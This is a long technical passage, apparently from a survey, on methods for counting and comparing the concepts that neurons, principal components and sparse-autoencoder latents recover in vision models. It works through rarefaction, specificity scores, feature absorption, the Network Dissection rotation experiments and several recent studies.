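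Distinct concepts can also be counted from a fixed list of labelled categories. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which examines whether SAEs from different seeds break up an input in the same way, has a suitable test. It uses six labelled image collections with 1,808 categories in total, including object classes, scenes, food, textures and facial emotions. For each category, the test uses 50 training images to select the most discriminative latent or the best five, then measures by AUPRC how well they detect the category in separate images. The number of categories above a chosen AUPRC would be the count of unique concepts. If five latents reach the threshold for a category but one doesn't, the dictionary has probably spread that concept over several latents. However, 1,000 of the categories are ImageNet objects and only 47 are textures, so a total would mostly measure objects. Counting each kind of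 concept separately would avoid this.

### Effective number and rarefaction

The unique-concept count treats a label on one unit the same as a label on a thousand. The effective number of concepts takes the distribution into account. If p_c is the share of labelled units that carry label c, then

effective number = exp(−Σ p_c ln p_c)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the labels. The effective number equals the unique-concept count when all labels are equally common, and is much smaller when a few labels dominate. For example, if 600 labels each have 20 of 12,000 latents, the effective number is 600. If one label, "animal", has 6,010 latents and the other 599 have ten each, the effective number is 49.

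That number is low because many latents repeat a label. The other 599 concepts may still be easy to find, so the effective number should accompany the count rather than replace it.

Rarefaction corrects for the number of units. Ecologists use it to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Here the units take the place of the animals caught, and the labels take the place of the species. Suppose a basis has N units, of which N_c carry label c, and an analyst draws n of them at random. There are C(N, n) possible draws, and C(N − N_c, n) of them contain no unit with label c. The expected number of labels in the draw is therefore

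E(n) = Σ_c [1 − C(N − N_c, n) / C(N, n)]

The formula also works when one unit can match several concepts, with N_c as the number of units that match concept c.

In this invented example, an SAE has 12,000 latents and 600 labels, with 20 latents per label. A random draw of 768 latents takes 6.4% of them, so each latent has a 93.6% chance of being left out. The chance of missing all 20 latents with a given label is about 0.936²⁰, or 0.27, so the draw should contain about 440 labels (73%). The table adds invented counts for neurons and for the poles of principal components, also with labels spread evenly.

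| Basis (invented figures) | Units | Labels | Labels per unit | Expected labels in 768 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 768 | 384 | 0.50 | 384 |
| Poles of principal components | 1,536 | 512 | 0.33 | 448 |
| SAE latents | 12,000 | 600 | 0.05 | 440 |

The SAE has the most labels overall, the neurons have the most labels per unit, and the principal components have the most labels in a subset of 768 units. Above about 930 units, the SAE has more labels than the components, and at 1,536 units the expected counts are 561 for the SAE and 512 for PCA. Even at 768 units, drawing one random subset from each basis instead of using the formula could easily put the SAE ahead, because its count varies by about 8 from draw to draw and PCA's by about 6.

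Labels per unit is the least useful of the three measures for comparing bases of different sizes. It tends to fall as a dictionary grows, because new latents often repeat existing labels. The raw count is biased in favor of larger dictionaries.

The rarefied count depends on how the labels are distributed across latents, so two SAEs with equal raw counts can have different rarefied counts. In the dictionary with 6,010 "animal" latents, a random draw of 768 latents is expected to contain about 291 labels, compared with 440 when the labels are evenly spread. A label with one latent has a 6.4% chance of appearing in the draw. If narrow concepts tend to have fewer latents than broad ones, rarefaction mainly removes narrow concepts, so a specificity score from the full dictionary doesn't describe the drawn subset.

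Units without an acceptable label also affect the count. Suppose that only 6,000 of the 12,000 latents have a label, and each of the 600 labels applies to ten latents. A random sample of 768 latents would cover about 290 labels if drawn from all the latents, but about 450 if drawn only from the labelled ones. The first figure is fairer for comparing bases because the unlabelled units are part of each basis. Dead latents should still be left out.

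The chance cutoff also has to change with the size of the draw, because it rises with the number of units searched. Applying the full dictionary's cutoff to a draw of 768 latents would disadvantage the SAE against 768 neurons.

### Testing uniqueness without labels

Repeated concepts can also be found without comparing labels, since two units that respond to the same images probably represent the same concept even if their labels differ. Pach and colleagues used this idea to test whether the latents of a Matryoshka SAE are distinct. The SAE had 12,288 latents and was trained on the last layer of CLIP. For each latent, they found the 16 ImageNet training images that activated it most. They excluded ten latents that had fewer than 16 activating images. For every pair of the remaining 12,278, they computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in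 either set.

Of the 75,368,503 pairs, 16,000 had at least one image in common. This is about 0.02%, although Pach and colleagues report more than 0.03%. Only 20 pairs had an index above 0.5, which requires at least 11 shared images out of 16. They conclude that the concepts are highly unique.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because 16 images are a tiny sample. Suppose two latents both represent a concept that appears in 1,300 images, about the size of an ImageNet class, and each latent's top 16 images are a random selection from those 1,300. The two sets would still have no overlap about 82% of the time.

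The same calculation applies to the whole dictionary. If it contained only 1,000 concepts, with 12 or 13 redundant latents for each, and different concepts never shared an image, about 69,000 pairs of latents would represent the same concept. Roughly 12,500 of those pairs (18%) would share a top image, fewer than the 16,000 that Pach and colleagues found. If every latent's top 16 images were instead drawn at random from all 1.28 million training images, about 15,000 pairs would overlap. The overlap count therefore can't distinguish a dictionary with 12,000 concepts from one with 1,000.

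Two latents with almost the same encoder weights would rank images in almost the same order and share most of their top 16. The scarcity of pairs with an index above 0.5 therefore suggests that the dictionary has few near-copies. The test gives much less evidence about latents that divide one concept's images between them.

Overlap among top images can also make different concepts look alike. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare concepts from two networks. They use sparse linear regression on one network's activations to predict how strongly each image expresses a concept from the other network, then correlate the predictions with the true values. They warn that dissimilar concepts can have the same top images but be uncorrelated on the rest. Their regression makes this more likely, because squared error gives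 the most weight to the largest values. They therefore look at the images with the largest overpredictions and underpredictions.

Using every image is clearly better than using 16, but the regression doesn't suit a comparison of bases on one layer. Every principal component is a weighted sum of the neurons, so a regression with a small enough penalty could predict it almost perfectly even if no single neuron resembled it. Correlating individual units avoids that problem.

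Correlation can also fail to detect that two latents represent the same concept. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of images, and one latent fires on a random half of those images while another fires on the other half. Both latents respond only to dogs, but their correlation is about −0.05, close to that of two unrelated units. This can plausibly happen in an SAE, because activating a second latent for the same concept uses up part of the sparsity budget.

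A merging rule based on correlation would also treat the bases unequally. The signed values of different principal components are uncorrelated by construction on the activations used to compute them, so the rule would hardly ever merge two components, however similar their labels. It could still merge neurons or latents, which would lower their counts.

### Measuring specificity

If an SAE finds 600 concepts and PCA finds 500, the SAE's concepts may still be broader. One way to check is to count the steps in WordNet from each label up to the most general synset, "entity". *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses the part of WordNet made up of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and all the broader synsets above them. Every concept in this set has example images, since an image of a Siamese cat is also an image of a cat, a mammal and an animal.

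Depth is a rough measure of specificity because WordNet divides some subjects more finely than others. "Mammal" and "guitar" are both nine steps below "entity", although "mammal" covers more than 200 ImageNet classes and "guitar" covers two. Some synsets also have several routes to "entity". "Dog" is 13 steps below it through "carnivore" and "canine", but eight through "domestic animal".

The number of ImageNet classes below a synset is a better guide to its specificity. If a label covers m of the 1,000 classes, its specificity can be expressed as log₂(1000/m). This gives about 3.1 for "dog", which covers 118 breeds, 9.0 for "guitar", which covers two classes, and 10.0 for a single class. The scale still depends on ImageNet's choice of classes, which includes far more kinds of dog than of guitar.

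Both measures describe a unit's label rather than the unit itself. If a program labels a unit "Siamese cat" when it responds to all cats, the unit looks more specific than it is. Measuring specificity from the images that activate the unit avoids relying on the label.

Pach and colleagues measured how specific each latent is using iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things arranged by biological classification. They took each latent's top 16 images and, for every pair, found the lowest group in the classification that contains both. The latent's score is the average depth of these groups. A score of 2 would mean that the images typically come from different classes of the same phylum.

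Pach and colleagues applied the measure to a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first few latents have to work without the later ones. They chose dictionary sizes, from 3 to 1,536 latents, to match the first five levels of the biological classification. The average depths, from the first set of latents to the last, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. They take this as a sign that the SAE's hierarchy can align with the biological classification. The later latents look more specific, but the alignment is loose. Latents that matched kingdoms would score about 1, whereas the first set scored 3.33, although that average covers only three latents.

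An average depth can also hide a polysemantic unit. Suppose eight of a latent's top 16 images show one species of butterfly and the other eight show one species of oak. Of the 120 pairs, 56 match at the species level (depth 7) and 64 have nothing in common (depth 0). The average is 3.27, about what a unit for a single class or order of animals would get. Plotting all the pairwise depths would reveal the two separate groups.

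A third approach counts the classes that activate a unit. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two latents of an SAE on CLIP fire on images of different species in CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. Latent 511 fired on 97% of western gull images and at least 70% of the images of nine other species, mostly gulls but also mallards and least terns. It fired on 53% of horned puffin images, 40% of white pelican images, and almost no images of warblers or hummingbirds. Latent 3067 fired on 60% of ringed kingfisher images, 40% of white-breasted kingfisher images, and 10% to 30% of the images of several other species, including a flycatcher and an albatross. Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret latent 511 as representing gull-like birds and latent 3067 as representing a head and throat pattern that occurs in unrelated species.

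The number of species a latent covers depends on the minimum share of a species' images on which it must fire. With a cutoff of 50%, latent 511 covers at least 11 species and latent 3067 covers one. With a cutoff of 10%, they cover at least 14 and at least nine. The effective number needs no cutoff and can be calculated here by replacing the label shares with each species' share of the latent's activity. Among the species that the paper lists, it is about 13 for latent 511 and about 7 for latent 3067.

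These numbers make latent 3067 look like the more specific of the two, but Chatzoudis and colleagues describe its concept as broader because it applies across species. Both descriptions are defensible, since an attribute such as "striped" can be visually precise and still occur in tigers, zebras and shirts. Counting classes will therefore make attributes look broader than objects. Specificity scores for objects and attributes need separate averages, or a basis that recovers more textures will appear less specific.

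### Why rare firing is not enough

The simplest measure of specificity is the firing rate, the share of images on which a unit is active. Narrow concepts tend to be rarer than the broader ones that contain them, so a low rate may indicate a narrow concept, though it can also have other causes.

The design of the SAE largely determines how often its latents activate on average. Doubling the dictionary size while keeping the same number of latents active per image halves this average rate, even if the new latents only duplicate the old ones.

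A broad concept can also be rare in a particular collection. "Vehicle" is still a broad concept even though vehicles hardly ever appear in photographs of birds.

A latent that rarely fires may represent a narrow concept, or it may fire on only some images of a broad one. Suppose a collection has 1,300 photographs of each of 118 dog breeds. One latent fires only on the 1,300 poodles, and another fires on 1,300 dogs chosen at random. Both have the same firing rate and a precision of 1 for "dog", but the effective number of breeds is 1 for the first latent and well over 100 for the second. A low firing rate is therefore evidence of a narrow concept only if the activating images are more like one another than other images of the broader concept are.

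The rate is also hard to compare across bases, because a principal component's rate reflects the threshold rather than the breadth of its concept. Network Dissection sets thresholds so that every unit is active at the same share of positions, so that share can't measure specificity. The share of images with at least one active position can still differ between units, but it depends partly on how much of each image the concept fills.

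### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting can raise both the number and specificity of concepts as an SAE's dictionary grows. A "dog" latent might split into latents for poodles, beagles and terriers, but this split alone doesn't show that the larger SAE has found anything new in the layer.

In a related problem called feature absorption, the SAE still has a latent for a general concept, but that latent doesn't fire on some examples because a narrower latent also represents the general concept there. For example, an SAE might have a "dog" latent that fires on every dog except poodles, and a "poodle" latent whose direction also includes "dog". Sparsity encourages this because the SAE can then represent a poodle with one active latent instead of two. Chatzoudis and colleagues use "absorption" more loosely for any concept that an SAE spreads over several latents.

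Absorption can remove a broad concept from the count. If latents for 80 of 118 equally common breeds absorb "dog", the general latent fires on only the other 38. Its precision is still 1, but its recall drops to 0.32 and its F1 to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the count includes up to 80 breeds but excludes "dog", which makes the SAE look more specific. An analyst can test for absorption by checking whether a few narrower latents fire on most of the dog photographs that the general latent misses. If they do, treating the general and narrower latents as one detector for "dog" restores the broad concept to the count.

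To test whether larger dictionaries only split concepts, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, a language model, and two SAEs on the larger Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a large SAE to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent has contributed something the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

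Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any direction in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. For Gemma, they set the cutoff at 0.4. They then moved step by step from the smaller SAE to the larger one by adding the novel latents, those below the cutoff, and exchanging groups of similar ones. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average.

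Larger SAEs therefore contain information that the smaller ones missed. But some of the reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes, each in one of three colours. A small SAE can represent them with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, two of which are active for each input. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. The larger SAE is sparser but contains no more information about the shapes.

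With ten colours and ten shapes, the number of latents could rise from 20, one for each colour and shape, to 100, one for each combination. If the vocabulary contained the combinations, the unique-concept count would rise fivefold, and each new concept would be more specific than the ones it replaced. If the vocabulary contained only the separate words, a "blue square" latent would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1 for both "blue" and "square", and the count might miss both concepts.

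Leask and colleagues also trained small SAEs, called meta-SAEs, on the decoder directions of larger ones. A meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers conclude that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Their experiments used language models, but training pushes vision SAEs towards sparse codes in the same way.

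A latent that can be broken down may still be worth counting. "Siamese cat" might decompose into "cat" and "pale with a dark face", but it is the kind of specific concept an analyst hopes to find. In a stitching test, a combination latent that still reduces the error when the latents for its parts are present carries information that they lack. If it doesn't reduce the error, the analyst can report it as a composition and give the count with and without such latents. Because no dictionary size is canonical, a claim that SAEs recover more concepts than PCA should hold over a range of sizes.

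### Concepts that several latents tile

Continuous concepts are even harder to count, because the latents that cover one may differ both in direction and in the inputs that activate them. Bhalla and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.1 8B, which represents years along a curve. In most of the SAEs they trained, some latents responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Counting these latents individually would give many narrow concepts, although together they represent one quantity.

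Finding such groups requires a suitable measure of similarity. Bhalla and colleagues compared five, using the top three latents for each of three concepts: colours, days of the week and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to recover the groups, and so did the correlation between activations. Conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, worked well. So did a method from physics, the Ising model. It records each latent i as s_i = 1 when active and −1 when not, and fits

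p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The numbers h_i account for how often each latent fires, and J_ij measures the direct connection between two latents after allowing for all the others. A positive J_ij means that they tend to fire together, and a negative one means that they avoid each other. Latents that divide a curve into separate stretches have strongly negative connections, since only one of them is active at any point. The method groups latents with strong connections of either sign.

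When they applied it without labels to an SAE with 64 active latents, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nonetheless call this kind of analysis an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. The comparison of similarity measures also covered only nine latents.

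In images, strong negative connections can also arise because two concepts rarely appear together. Beaches and kitchens are seldom in the same photograph, so their latents may rarely be active together even though they represent separate concepts. The two poles of a principal component can never be active together, so the method would tend to group them as well. This grouping is correct for a component that runs from dark to bright, but wrong if one pole responds to dog snouts and the other to wheels. An analyst therefore has to check whether the images along each group form a gradual sequence. If they do, the group should count as one continuous concept in every basis, whether it consists of ten latents or a single component.

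### Claims that a concept is missing

Counting concepts exclusive to one basis is also difficult because a search may miss a concept that is present. For example, Thasarathan and colleagues identified features for depth and perspective as unique to DINOv2, but Ferrando and colleagues later found apparent matches for both in Gemma 3's vision encoder, a version of SigLIP. They described the latents of an SAE on the encoder's middle layer, kept about 5,000 whose descriptions passed two quality checks, and used a text model to search those descriptions by meaning.

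They call the finding anecdotal, and the match for depth is doubtful. The depth latent's description refers to a "blurred, out-of-focus background", so it may respond to blur rather than distance. The perspective latent, which they describe in terms of converging, receding lines, is more convincing. Together, the two results show how easily a new dictionary or search method can overturn a claim of uniqueness, though neither proves that the two models represent the same concept.

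An analyst who claims that an SAE recovers a concept that PCA misses should also report the score of PCA's best match, since a component just below the threshold is very different from one at chance level. The analyst should train the SAE several times before claiming that it lacks a concept. If an SAE finds a concept in half of its training runs, four runs will all miss it about 6% of the time.

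Training a logistic regression to detect the concept from the original activations also helps show whether the layer contains it. If the regression succeeds, the full set of principal components contains the concept too, because PCA only rotates the data. If PCA still missed the concept, that is because no single pole of a component matches it.

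## Results for neurons, rotated axes and principal components

In 2017, Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to test whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Earlier work had found the combinations just as easy to interpret, which would make the choice of axes arbitrary. For this test they introduced the unique-concept count, which they called the number of unique detectors.

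### Rotating AlexNet's neurons

Bau and colleagues used the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The layer has 256 channels. They drew a rotation matrix Q at random, with every rotation of the 256-dimensional space equally likely, and labelled the rotated axes as if they were neurons. The rotated axes had 80% fewer unique detectors than the neurons. Lost information can't explain the drop, because multiplying by Qᵀ undoes the rotation exactly.

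Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes gradually and found fewer unique detectors as the rotation grew. They used Q^α, which follows the shortest path from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation Q at α = 1. For a random rotation in this many dimensions, the cosine similarity between a neuron's axis and its rotated version averages about sin(πα)/(πα), which is 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1.

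The rotated axes would still match far fewer concepts than the neurons if their negative poles were counted. Network Dissection leaves these poles out because it uses only a unit's highest values. Reversing every axis gives another equally likely rotation, so the negative poles should match about as many concepts as the positive ones. Counting both could therefore at most double the average, from 20% of the neurons' count to 40%.

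The experiment is good evidence that this layer's neurons match more named concepts than arbitrary axes do, but it doesn't rule out a better set of axes. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 free angles, so a random one has practically no chance of finding a particular better set. If the ideal axes were each 30 degrees away from a neuron, the neurons would still match far more concepts than random rotations, but fewer than the ideal axes. The experiment also doesn't show how principal components would perform, because the data determine their directions.

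### The role of the activation function

AlexNet applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, which could explain why its neurons are special. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis an activation function σ allows. They look for invertible matrices A that have a matching invertible matrix B such that

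σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

If B exists, the next layer can undo the change by adjusting its weights. For a ReLU, B exists only when A does nothing more than reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. A rotation by 45 degrees, for example, has no B. If two neurons have the values −1 and −3, the ReLU sets both to zero. Rotating first can turn these values into 1.4 and −2.8, and the ReLU then keeps the 1.4. No matrix B can turn two zeros into 1.4. Without an activation function, B exists for every invertible A, so nothing at that point in the network distinguishes the neuron axes from others.

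In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Godfrey and colleagues changed the basis just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell much less when they reordered and rescaled the channels than when they applied a random rotation. Bau and colleagues' rotation did not reduce accuracy because it came after the layer's computation, where it can be undone.

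Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the Network Dissection experiment on three ImageNet classifiers. The first was an ordinary ResNet50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block. The second was a ResNet50 that they trained without this ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point. As the rotation increased, the share of interpretable units fell in the ordinary ResNet50, stayed constant in the modified ResNet50 and rose in the ConvNeXt.

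This suggests that the ReLU is the cause. The modified ResNet50 is stronger evidence than ConvNeXt, which differs from ResNet50 in many other ways. However, both models without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept, whichever basis was used. Removing the ReLU therefore left the neurons about as poor as random axes, rather than making every direction interpretable. Because the share of neurons that matched a concept was already low, it also had less room to fall when the axes were rotated.

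The measures also differ. Godfrey and colleagues plot the share of units that match some concept, whereas Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts. If a rotation turned ten units that matched ten different objects into ten units that all matched "sky", the share would stay the same but the count would fall from ten to one.

For vision transformers, the theory predicts an advantage for feed-forward hidden units but not for residual-stream coordinates. But Godfrey and colleagues caution that their analysis omits the effects of regularisation and the training algorithm. Adam, a common optimiser for transformers, adapts its step size to each parameter separately, so training could favour the coordinate axes even where the architecture doesn't.

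Their work also gives some evidence that neurons in separately trained networks correspond to a considerable extent, but not one to one. They joined the early layers of one small network to the later layers of another, trained from a different seed, and allowed the connection only to reorder and rescale channels. The combined network's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the originals' at all but one of the layers tested. When the connection could mix channels freely, the gap nearly disappeared.

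### Principal components against neurons in AlexNet

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared neurons with principal components in every layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The comparison goes back to a 2021 thesis by Dey, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, which helps explain why they used such an old network.

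They call an explanation complete if it accurately reflects what the network computes, and measure completeness in two ways. One is the share of activation variance that the top units explain. In fc1, AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components (about 1%) explain 80% of the variance, while the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance (68%) are needed to explain the same share.

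PCA never needs more components than neurons to explain a given share of the variance, because its components are computed to explain as much variance as possible. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it shows that the neurons are strongly correlated. If 100 neurons all tracked the brightness of an image equally well, one component would explain all of their variance, while it would take 80 neurons to explain 80% of it, even though both sets would represent the same single concept. The activations are also taken before the ReLU, so some of the variance is in negative values that never reach the rest of the network.

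The other measure is ablation, which means removing units to see how accuracy changes. Dey and colleagues removed more and more units in order of variance and measured how often the network's top answer was right on ImageNet's validation images. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons.

This is better evidence that the components matter to the network, since a direction can have high variance without affecting the output. But removing 42 components from fc1 takes away 80% of the variance, far more than removing 42 neurons does. Comparing the effect of removing 42 components with that of removing 2,782 neurons would show whether components matter more for the same amount of variance.

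For the user study, the researchers chose points along each unit's axis, from its lowest observed value to its highest, and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. These patches formed a row that should change gradually from left to right. Each of 22 participants saw a row in the right order and a shuffled version of it, and picked the one that showed a coherent transition. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants chose correctly more often with components than with neurons in every layer. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer (conv2) and the first two fully connected layers (fc1 and fc2).

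The test favours units that change gradually over a wide range. A neuron that responds only to dog snouts may have a clear concept at its highest values and nothing recognisable below them. The way the rows are built also puts neurons at a disadvantage, because a single neuron has little influence on which patches are closest. If all 4,096 neurons in fc1 had the same variance, and that variance were the unit, the squared distance from a target point to a typical patch would be about 4,096. Matching a target three standard deviations along one neuron's axis would reduce it by about 9, or 0.2%, so almost the same patches would be closest at every point on the axis. The top 42 components have on average 78 times a neuron's variance, so matching a target three standard deviations along one of them makes a difference of about 17%.

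Participants could therefore have trouble putting a neuron's row of images in order even if the images that most activate the neuron all show the same thing. The study shows that people can follow a component's gradual change more easily than a neuron's, but not that they would find fewer concepts in the neurons' top images than in the components'.

An earlier workshop paper suggests that PCA's axes aren't the best available either. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial layer of 28 edge-detecting filters that differ in three known properties: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether they run from dark to light or from light to dark. PCA recovered the spacing and the direction of contrast but missed the angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks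 for directions whose values are statistically independent and doesn't require them to be perpendicular, recovered all three properties, while NMF recovered none.

The same paper looked for seven properties that earlier studies of individual neurons had suggested in the first two layers of InceptionV1, another image classifier. With 16 components, PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second, while ICA found all seven in both. The researchers suspect that PCA found fewer because its axes must be perpendicular. They judged by eye whether a component showed a property, and warn that people more easily notice changes they already expect, so the difference between five and seven is tentative.

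### Why the results are compatible

The two AlexNet experiments measured different things. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct named concepts across a whole basis and found that neurons are special. Dey and colleagues asked how much the most important units explain and whether people can understand them, and found that neurons are a poor choice. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a basis can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

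Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and each neuron's value is the sum of brightness, which all the neurons share, and a concept of its own, such as "striped" or "wheel". All these signals are independent and have a variance of 1. The first principal component then weights all the neurons equally. It explains 50.5% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.995 with brightness. It takes 51 neurons to explain as much variance, but each neuron has a correlation of 0.71 with its own concept, so together the neurons cover 100 concepts. The remaining 99 components all have equal variance, so the choice of axes for them is arbitrary, and PCA will usually return mixtures of many concepts.

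In this layer, the top component would score higher on explained variance, and probably in the user study too because images along it go steadily from dark to bright, but the neurons would score higher on unique concepts. An analyst would have to run Network Dissection on both poles of every principal component, in the same layer as the rotation experiment, to find out whether AlexNet resembles the example. Dey and colleagues suggested in 2020 that Broden, the image collection behind Network Dissection, could be used to label such components, but their comparison with neurons relied on the user study.

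The AlexNet results may also not carry over to newer models. The interactive page for the 2025 paper includes principal components for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ten layers of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but shows neurons only for AlexNet. Explained variance is a particularly poor guide in models such as DINOv2-base without registers, where a single component dominates the patch activations.

### Reading classes from the signs of coordinates

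More recently, Nalagatla argues in *Bag of Dims* that transformers don't need a new basis. In this proposal, the sign of each coordinate represents content and its size represents confidence. A feature is a set of coordinates with a consistent pattern of signs, and an input's score for that feature is the share of those coordinates whose signs match the pattern. Most of the evidence comes from language models, but one experiment from 2026 compares DINOv2 with ViT-Base, a supervised image classifier of the same size.

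The experiment uses the 768 coordinates of the class token after the last layer, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. For each of 12 broad classes, it measures how well the sign of a single coordinate separates the class from other images:

AUC = max[(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)/2, (1 − p⁺ + p⁻)/2]

Here p⁺ is the share of the class's images on which the coordinate is positive, and p⁻ is the same share for the other images. A coordinate that is positive on 80% of cat images and 30% of other images scores 0.75. A class passes if at least one coordinate scores above 0.70. Nine of the 12 classes passed for DINOv2 and 11 for ViT-Base.

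The table shows seven of the classes. The last column gives the number of coordinates that would exceed 0.70 by chance for a random set of images of the same size, if every coordinate were positive on half of all images.

| Class | Images | DINOv2: best AUC | DINOv2: coordinates above 0.70 | ViT-Base: best AUC | ViT-Base: coordinates above 0.70 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
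| Primate | 18 | 0.819 | 30 | 0.808 | 107 | 0.1 |
| Cat | 13 | 0.780 | 26 | 0.807 | 48 | 2.6 |
| Furniture | 12 | 0.749 | 2 | 0.729 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Flower | 11 | 0.736 | 9 | 0.759 | 29 | 9.0 |
| Bird | 38 | 0.701 | 1 | 0.744 | 8 | under 0.1 |
| Dog | 118 | 0.666 | 0 | 0.758 | 8 | under 0.1 |
| Food | 46 | 0.697 | 0 | 0.679 | 0 | under 0.1 |

With so few images, a fixed threshold of 0.70 is too lenient. On this calculation, DINOv2's results for flowers and furniture and ViT-Base's result for furniture are no better than chance. The other results that pass are too strong to be luck. Nalagatla also compared the classes with random sets of images one layer earlier, where all 12 classes scored above the 95th percentile of the random sets in both models. So single coordinates carry some information about broad classes.

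That is much less than matching a concept in the sense of Network Dissection. DINOv2's best coordinate for primates has an AUC of 0.819, the highest score in the experiment. A coordinate that was positive on every primate and on 36% of the other images would get the same score. Only about 5% of the images it was positive on would show a primate, so "primate" would be a poor label for it.

Combining coordinates works better than using them one at a time. A pattern of 50 coordinates separated animals from everything else with an AUC of 0.831 for DINOv2 and 0.977 for ViT-Base. But these scores reveal almost nothing about what any one coordinate represents. If 50 independent coordinates were each positive on 60% of animals and 40% of other images, each would have an AUC of only 0.60, but the number of positive coordinates would have an AUC of about 0.98. A labelling method that examined these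 coordinates one at a time would find no unit for "animal".

Nalagatla's experiments on language models support this reading. Flipping the signs of a concept's coordinates while the model was running suppressed the concept only when roughly 200 to 500 of them were flipped. Flipping a single one had no effect. If a concept depends on hundreds of coordinates, it is a direction that runs diagonally across them, which is the case PCA and sparse dictionaries were meant to handle.

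The other vision results don't depend on the coordinate axes either. Using only the 768 signs, Nalagatla labeled each image as animal or not by copying the label of the image with the most similar sign pattern. This was right for 93% of images with DINOv2 and 96% with ViT-Base, compared with 60% by chance. Random directions would probably do about as well. The expected share of random directions on which two activations differ in sign is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so similar activations have similar sign patterns in almost any basis.

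Nalagatla also found that a small neural network detected animals hardly better than logistic regression (0.938 against 0.931 for DINOv2), and concluded that relationships between coordinates are negligible. But logistic regression takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so it uses a direction in activation space, and it could use the same direction after any rotation. The result shows that a flat boundary separates the classes well, whichever axes describe the space. Only the single-coordinate scores could show whether the axes are special, and they would need to be compared with scores on randomly rotated activations, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet.

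## Results for sparse dictionaries against principal components and neurons

Only one published study appears to count the concepts recovered by a model's own coordinates, its principal components and SAE latents using the same score, and it uses embeddings of satellite images. For ordinary photographs, the evidence comes from tests that measure other things, such as how well a basis separates known objects or how similar the images that most activate a unit are.

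### A direct count on satellite images

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly with AlphaEarth, a Google model that describes every 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers. They also used Tessera, a similar model with 128 numbers per square. Their SAEs had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per pixel. The vocabulary came from 14 published maps of features including land cover, soil types, roads and landforms. On AlphaEarth, 159 map classes were common enough to score.

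A unit matches a class if

max(AUC, 1 − AUC) ≥ τ

where the AUC measures how well the unit's value separates pixels of the class from other pixels. Taking the larger of the two values gives a unit credit for either pole. The table shows how many classes at least one unit matches.

| Basis | Units (AlphaEarth / Tessera) | AlphaEarth, τ = 0.60 | AlphaEarth, τ = 0.65 | Tessera, τ = 0.60 | Tessera, τ = 0.65 |
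|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 64 / 128 | 151 | 147 | 133 | 127 |
| PCA | 64 / 128 | 153 | 143 | 132 | 123 |
| ICA | 64 / 128 | 149 | 128 | 115 | 94 |
| NMF | 64 / 128 | 139 | 114 | 131 | 122 |
| ReLU SAE | 1,024 | 111 | 87 | 74 | 45 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 1,024 | 140 | 116 | 111 | 80 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 1,024 | 146 | 126 | 117 | 98 |
| SAE with frozen random decoder | 1,024 | 129 | 110 | – | – |
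| Untrained random dictionary | 1,024 | 120 | 88 | – | – |

The raw coordinates and the principal components covered more classes than any SAE, although the SAEs had 8 to 16 times as many units.

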